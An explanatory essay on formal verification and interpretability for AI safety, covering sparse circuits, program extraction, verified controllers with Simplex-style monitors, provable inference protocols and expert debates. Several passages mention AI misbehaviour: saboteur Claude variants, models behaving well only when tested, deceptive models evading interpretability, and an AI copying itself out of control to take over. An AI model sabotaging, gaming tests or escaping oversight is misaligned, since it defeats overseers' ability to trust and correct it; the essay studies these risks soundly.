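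The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still solved it, replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

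The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron activates at any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Removing these nodes from the full model severely damages its performance on the task, while removing everything else does not.

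A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the whole text so far. If the average is high enough, the model writes two brackets. The average falls as the text gets longer, however. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers found this flaw by reading the circuit before any test exposed it, as a programmer can find a bug by reading code.

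Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of equal ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Wider models improve this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. Even in the small models, each explanation took a researcher about a day. The circuit for brackets would have been hard to find without examples of the task, because its parts have hundreds of other connections.

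Later work has examined single connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The study used one of OpenAI's sparse models and another trained on simple stories, so it is evidence that sparse models are readable but doesn't show whether they can be scaled up.

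Gao's team also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with small translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single versus double quotation marks and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. If this works for larger models, developers could keep the ordinary model, which is more efficient, and train a sparse counterpart only for behaviour that matters to them, such as deception.

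### From a network to a program

Some researchers discard the network after training and keep a program extracted from it. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues presented MIPS, which automates this. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on 62 small algorithmic tasks. MIPS extracted a correct Python program for 32 of them.

One kind of task is to add two binary numbers, reading their digits from right to left. The network has to carry information from one step to the next, and it does so in a list of real numbers called its hidden state. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns the task and simplifies its weights in ways that do not change its answers. If the hidden state then takes only a few separate values, such as 0.31 and −1.70, MIPS renames them as whole numbers or bits, here 0 and 1. It then lists how each value and each input lead to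 the next value and the output, and searches for a short formula that fits the list. For addition, the result could look like this:

```
carry = 0
for a, b in digit_pairs:
    total = a + b + carry
    output(total % 2)
    carry = total // 2
```

Ordinary verification works on the extracted program because it has whole-number variables and a loop with a simple invariant. After k steps, the number written so far plus carry · 2^k equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last k binary digits of each input. One line of algebra shows that each step preserves this, so the program is correct for inputs of any length. No algorithm can settle such questions for all recurrent networks, but none is needed here because the proof uses the extracted program. The proof covers only that program, so an engineer who wants its guarantee has to run the program instead of the network.

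GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30 of the 62 tasks by writing programs directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. That comparison is dated, because current language models write far better code. MIPS still shows that training can find an algorithm without using human code, and that an automated method can sometimes extract it from the weights. But MIPS works only if the hidden state falls into a few separate values. It failed on nearly half of the tasks, most of which a programmer could solve in a few lines, and nobody has found such a hidden program in a pedestrian detector.

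Extraction can also produce an approximate copy of a network. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained decision trees, which are nested yes-or-no questions, to copy the actions of trained networks. They proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. The trees don't have to match the networks exactly, because the proofs are about the trees. In 2023 Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen restricted a transformer's design before training so that a computer could rewrite the trained model as a Python program.

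### Controllers with a stability proof

Networks that steer machines can be small enough to verify, but a small size alone is not enough. Bukhari and colleagues planned their network for the Lego track with verification in mind, and shrank the photographs and removed the colour to keep it small. They also trained a second version with the robustness requirement in its loss:

loss = (error in the predicted position) + λ · (violation of the requirement).

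They measured the violation by searching for the alteration of each photograph that moved the predicted position most. The second version met the requirement far more often in their tests, but the limits that the verification tool computed for the example photograph hardly changed. The limits on the horizontal position were 9 and 107 for the first version and 8 and 107 for the second. As with the teachers on CIFAR-10, the loss contained an attack but no bounds, so training did not optimize for tighter bounds. The network also used two operations, max-pooling and tanh, that many verifiers handle badly or not at all, so a team that wants a proof has to choose its verifier before its network.

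Researchers have had more success with stability, the property that a controller always brings a machine back to its target. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

Suppose a cart stands at distance x from its mark, with negative numbers for positions to the left. Without help, the distance grows by a fifth at each step. A motor can push with a force u of at most 1 in either direction, and a network with two ReLU nodes sets the force:

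next x = 1.2x + u

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1)

Close to the mark, u equals −0.7x and each step halves the distance. Beyond a distance of about 1.4, the motor pushes with its full force. To the right of the mark, the next position is then 1.2x − 1, which is less than x when x is less than 5. The left side is the mirror image. The distance |x| is therefore a Lyapunov function for every starting point closer than 5, and the cart returns to the mark from all of them. From a distance of 6, the cart moves to 6.2 and keeps moving away because the motor is too weak to bring it back.

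V is harder to write down for a drone. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues trained V together with the controller, searched for states in which V failed to fall, and trained further on those. They then used α,β-CROWN to prove that V falls throughout a region of states. Their examples included a pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and in some cases the controller had access to only part of the machine's state.

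These proofs cover behaviour that engineers care about, which most robustness proofs do not. They are possible because the drone has few state variables and its motion follows known equations. The proofs apply only to those equations, so a gust of wind that the equations leave out can still knock the drone over.

### A simple controller in reserve

A network too large to verify can still be part of a verified system. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement now known as the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method). A complicated controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which the simple one couldn't recover.

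The cart's two-node network can serve as the reserve controller for a much larger network that moves the cart around to do some job. At every step, a monitor takes the force u that the large network proposes and applies one rule:

if |1.2x + u| ≤ 4.9, use u; otherwise use the reserve controller.

If the cart starts within 4.9 of its mark, it never leaves that range. When the monitor accepts u, the rule keeps the cart within the range. When the monitor rejects u, the reserve controller moves the cart to a distance of at most 1.2 · 4.9 − 1 = 4.88. The proof doesn't depend on the large network, so it holds even if that network has a trillion weights or outputs random numbers.

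The proof depends on the equation of motion. If a draught can push the cart a further 0.05 at each step, it can move from 4.9 to 4.93, and the guarantee fails. The engineer then has to lower the limit to 4.75 and make the monitor allow for the draught. Every such margin restricts the large network further, and a monitor with a wide margin may interrupt it when nothing is wrong.

The American F-16 fighter has had a similar system for human pilots since 2014. It takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several pilots. The system needs a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot.

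This is probably the easiest way to get a guarantee for a system with a learned part, because it doesn't require retraining or even inspecting the network. It works for hazards that simple code can measure, such as height, distance or speed. If the position x came from a second network that interprets camera pictures, the proof would hold only when that network was right. For the same reason, no simple monitor can catch a pedestrian detector that misses a person, because the monitor would have to recognise people itself. There also isn't always a safe action to fall back on, such as a cart returning to its mark. A car on a freeway, for example, can't simply stop.

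### Verified software for running models

All these guarantees assume that the software correctly implements the network's definition. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used the proof assistant Lean to build Certigrad, a system for training networks. They proved that the gradients it computes, which determine how training changes the weights, are correct on average over the random samples it draws. The proof ignores rounding errors and assumes that the matrix routines are correct. TorchLean doesn't verify such routines either.

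Those routines are hard to verify, and they change with every generation of chips. An alternative is to leave the program unverified and check each result. Compiler developers do this too, when checking a step's output is easier than proving the step correct. When a language model runs on somebody else's server, checking its results requires cryptography, because the customer has neither the weights nor the computing power to repeat the computation.

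### Proof of which model replied

A customer who pays for one model may receive answers from a cheaper one, or an intruder on the server may alter the answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a reply. Anthropic had promised such a prototype earlier, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, which also describes an alternative that relies on security features built into the chips.

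Proofs of this kind are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose the server claims that A times B is C. The customer can pick a random list of numbers r, compute Br, multiply A by the result, and compare it with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and if the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Real systems use more elaborate protocols, in which the customer never needs the matrices. Before any requests, the provider publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights that makes it infeasible to substitute different weights later.

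Such protocols work with whole numbers, so Anthropic's team first turned the model into an integer version. They used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. By default, each proof then establishes one statement:

given this text of up to 1,024 tokens, the integer version of the committed model ranks this token highest as the next one.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, sets out several limits of FlashProve. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than whether each token was the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to pick their words. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof accepts it as a shorter reply. The integer version's top choice also differs from the usual 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

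Anthropic's team also proved three theorems about the protocol in Lean. They state that an honest provider can always convince the customer, that a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so, and that the proof the customer receives reveals nothing about the weights. These theorems do not cover all the code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the customer can choose between two checking programs. The slow one is written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only what the second theorem covers. The fast one is written in C++ and agreed with the slow one on every test. The program that produces the proofs is unverified. A bug in it could leak information about the weights, but should not make a false statement pass, because the second theorem allows for a provider that runs any program. Anthropic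 does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, and somebody has to compare them by hand.

Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. Pogorelec puts the overhead of producing one at about 72 times the normal computation per graphics processor, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. With that overhead, a provider could produce proofs for an audit or a sample of its traffic, but not for every reply.

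Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including the random choices and where the reply ends. It took 92.5 seconds and about 6 cents to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. However, its proofs are larger, at 135 megabytes for that sequence, and they do not hide the weights, so Sable suits only open models.

Sable's integer model fixes every rounding step in advance, so it gives the same result on every machine. Szász and colleagues used rounding to make verifiers give wrong results. A model like Sable's would help with this problem, because a theorem about it would hold for what the machine computes. But exactness reduces quality, since the integer model's top token matched the 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions.

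Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that both kinds of proof apply to a substitute model, not the one that providers serve to customers. If the substitute would have picked a different word, an honest provider running the ordinary model may be unable to produce a proof. Song's system leaves the ordinary model in place, checks a random sample of its calculations and accepts small rounding differences. The resulting guarantee is weaker. At the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The system can therefore catch a provider that routes whole requests to a cheaper model, but not one that tampers with a few important words.

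In the formula M ⊨ P, these proofs establish which M produced an output but leave open every other property P, including any about how the model behaves. If Treutlein and colleagues had served their saboteur versions of Claude through FlashProve, each act of sabotage could have come with a valid proof, because the committed weights did produce it. The proof is equally valid whether the model's answer is true or false. It also doesn't cover the training data or what the model would do with a different prompt.

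It can make other evidence more useful, though. A supplier may update a model after a safety test, but if the testers record the commitment to the tested weights and customers ask for proofs, replies from different weights will fail verification.

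## Expert judgement on which tools could close the gap

Work on verifiers, circuit tracing and networks with built-in guarantees draws on the same researchers and money. No experiment can show which will produce useful results over the next decade, so funders and laboratories rely partly on the judgement of people who know the tools.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws on interviews with senior specialists and a later workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for AI security. Each priority's importance score was its average rating, and its cost-effectiveness score weighed importance against the effort required and the work already under way. The organisers used these scores to draw up separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities.

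Rankings of this kind are imprecise. If the 14 ratings of each priority typically differ from their average by one point, the average is uncertain by about 1/√14, or 0.27 points. Two priorities 0.1 points apart could then easily swap places if 14 different people rated them. A group of formal-methods researchers might also favour verification more than a mixed group would. The exercise dates from July 2026, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their largest machine-written proofs. Such ratings can show where experts would put money and effort, but not whether a tool will work.

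### A researcher who left formal methods and came back

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains why Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London turned to fuzzing after twelve years of work mainly on formal methods. Fuzzing found bugs in programs of millions of lines, whereas formal methods did not scale.

Part of the trouble was the length of proofs. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the statement's length, so a statement twice as long needs a proof four times as long. Proofs also take a lot of work to update. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, it spent about a person-year bringing the proofs up to date.

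More automatic tools have a different weakness. A verifier such as Dafny relies on a general-purpose solver that uses rules of thumb, so a working proof can fail after somebody renames a variable. Engineers at Amazon reported that this fragility grew with their code until it delayed deployments. Donaldson had hoped to avoid most of these problems with GPUVerify, a tool for programs that run as thousands of parallel threads on graphics processors. It checks for a single kind of fault, in which two threads use the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one writes to it. Solver fragility remained a problem even for this narrow task.

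Donaldson now thinks that AI may let formal methods scale, and dates the change to the models of late 2025. With their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He has since started Keystone, a project to build formally verified software for serving language models. The British government's research agency ARIA funds it, so Donaldson has a stake in the outcome. But he had given up on the field's practical promise for a decade, so his change of mind is more informative than continued enthusiasm would be.

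### The case for guarantees

Keystone aims at the software around a model, but Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wanted proofs to cover much more. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they discuss a scenario in which terrorists use a very capable AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with AI-controlled drones. They would require a safety proof at each step, so that neither the machine that makes the DNA nor the drones would run without one.

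They argue for proof over testing because a proof does not depend on how clever the attacker is. A tester may miss an input that a better attacker finds, but if a theorem covers every input, the attacker has to target something the theorem assumes, such as the hardware. Omohundro has since described the goal as designing systems so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break stated safety criteria, which requires someone to decide which adversaries belong in the class.

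In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Wing, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

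In the small example of the cart with a reserve controller, the equation of motion is the world model, the rule that the cart must stay within 4.9 of its mark is the specification, and a few lines of algebra serve as the verifier. The world model takes the place of E in Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P.

For all but simple systems, the world model will be uncertain, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Where the modeller can assign probabilities, for instance to the strength of a gust of wind, the proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm. Where nobody can assign probabilities, the model has to include several possibilities, and the limit must hold for the worst of them. A guarantee can therefore be a statement such as "the probability of harm is below one in a million", and does not have to rule out harm entirely.

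### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software would not fail through its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

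The objection can be put as a small calculation. Let b be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and q the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ b + q.

If b is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the total is still about one in a hundred. A better verifier can lower only b, so it would barely change the total. Lowering q requires knowledge of the world.

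Dickson thinks that q will stay large for the threats people worry about most. To predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful, a model would have to simulate the virus in a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Such a simulation also needs initial data, and Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, even writing the specification is infeasible, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and the effect of a chatbot's reply depends on who passes it on and where.

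A commenter on Dickson's Alignment Forum article replied that he had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They had suggested, for example, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. None of these requires a simulated human body. For the synthesiser, the specification could be that the machine never makes a sequence containing a stretch of DNA from a fixed list, which a program can check by treating the sequences as strings of letters.

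The narrower specification makes the proof feasible but protects against less. The synthesiser could still make a dangerous virus that is not on the list, including a newly designed one, which was the point of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario. The proof would also have to connect the control software to the chemistry inside the machine, so a small part of Dickson's objection still applies.

Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones. This answer works against Rice's theorem but less well here, because engineers can redesign a synthesiser or a chip but not the immune system or the voters who read a chatbot's output. Omohundro concedes that replacing today's technology with provably safe systems will be hard and "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

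Dickson also points out that no physical system in use comes with the kind of guarantee Tegmark and Omohundro want, although one would be worth a lot of money. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, for example, and still offer no proof that the cars won't crash. Omohundro wants carmakers to supply machine-checkable certificates that cover several levels of analysis, including the risk that somebody takes over many vehicles at once to block roads. Proofs about access to the cars' computers look achievable with current methods, but Waymo's evidence about crashes is still a count of miles and injuries.

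### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put public money into mathematical guarantees for AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. When ARIA published the programme's first plan in early 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under such guarantees. By doing so, it also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify.

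In the second version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI*, written in May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, explains why this changed. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled the programme's machine learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models into verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. Neither reason concerns whether world models are feasible, so the change doesn't settle the argument with Dickson. But it moves the early work to cybersecurity, where his objections are weakest because the systems consist largely of symbols.

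Much of the money goes into infrastructure for AI agents that write large numbers of proofs. Ammann wants to replace files of proof text with a database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. Many agents could work on separate copies of the database and merge the results. The programme also relies on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the Lyapunov functions that show a controller is stable. An AI can search for the certificate, and only the small program that checks it has to be trustworthy.

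The larger ambition survives as research on theory. ARIA is looking for a common mathematical language in which people can combine models of software, physical machines and chance. A specification in such a language might compare an AI system with doing nothing. For an electricity grid, it could read

P(blackout with the AI in control) − P(blackout without it) ≤ δ,

where δ is the extra risk that the grid's operator will accept. Somebody has to choose δ, and Ammann treats this as a political question as much as a technical one, since the people who bear the risk may disagree about it. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests checking consistency instead of correctness.

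The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists questions ARIA still can't answer, including how far its approach depends on AI systems being well behaved. A proof checker guards against bad proofs but not bad specifications or models, which people also want AI to help write. Ammann says ARIA is watching whether it should assume that the most advanced AI models stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

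### Amodei and Nanda on interpretability

Interpretability researchers hope to judge a model directly, without a world model or a full specification. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, which would reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit and tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it to find a problem, fix it and check whether the fix worked. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was confident that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, but feared that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive first, in 2026 or 2027.

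The following month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in effect replied with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued mainly that current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so an analyst who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether there is none or whether the tools missed it. He did not think that behavioural tests could provide high reliability either, because a capable model might behave well only when tested. He recommended using several imperfect methods together.

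Suppose that 5% of models are deceptive, and that a tool detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. If it finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A second tool of the same quality would lower it to about 0.05% if the two tools' errors were independent. If both miss the same models, the second tool adds almost nothing. Such tools are worth having, but they make deception less likely rather than proving its absence, as a theorem would, and nobody knows how accurate they are on models that really deceive people.

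Amodei and Nanda have since kept their positions, with some change of emphasis. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still counted interpretability among the main defences against AI that acts against its developers' wishes, alongside better training, monitoring and transparency laws. Nanda told the *80,000 Hours* podcast in September 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and both his team and Anthropic's have since chosen narrower goals. Experiments with planted behaviour, such as AuditBench, mostly support Nanda's caution, and their results fall well short of Amodei's goal for 2027.

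*Position* (2026) sees the same weakness in behavioural tests but reaches a conclusion closer to Amodei's. It argues that such tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for, and that evidence about a model's mechanisms is needed. It describes a pattern in which the rush to release products, competition between states, and the appeal of problems on which researchers can make progress together reward evidence about behaviour over evidence about mechanisms, though it makes no claim about cause. It adds that an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read documentation can't check a claim about internal mechanisms, however good the tools are. Nanda's objection applies even to an auditor with full access.

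### Shared priorities and remaining disputes

Verified infrastructure has the widest support. Omohundro wants it for the chips that run AI, Donaldson for the software that serves models, and Ammann for critical systems generally. Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software and objects only to promises about the physical world. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* similarly points out that a proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. It still favours hardening infrastructure, because an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control would find it harder to take over if, for instance, the power grid were well protected. That threat may justify more spending on protection than ordinary attackers do.

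These experts also largely agree that people need better ways to write and check specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that look for hidden assumptions and surprising cases. For learned components, the data is part of the specification, and AI that writes proofs does not help people specify or collect it. A committee of the US National Academies names a research gap here in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025): the lack of good tools for stating what data a component needs and for collecting data that meet those requirements.

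Experts disagree about how much must be established before a system goes into use, and Tegmark and Omohundro want the proof first. In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). The two approaches can coexist. ARIA's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model, and a main controller, monitor and backup controller arranged much like the cart's. But a monitor helps only if somebody can still intervene after the alarm, which is easier with a power station than with a virus.

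Experts disagree most sharply about timing. Omohundro expects AI to make verified design fast and cheap soon, and thinks society should prepare now. Dickson doubted in 2024 that AI would greatly improve models of the physical world before the dangers arrived. The machine-written proofs of 2026 support Omohundro's forecast for software, but they aren't evidence against Dickson's view, because none of them required a new model of a body, a crowd or a street.
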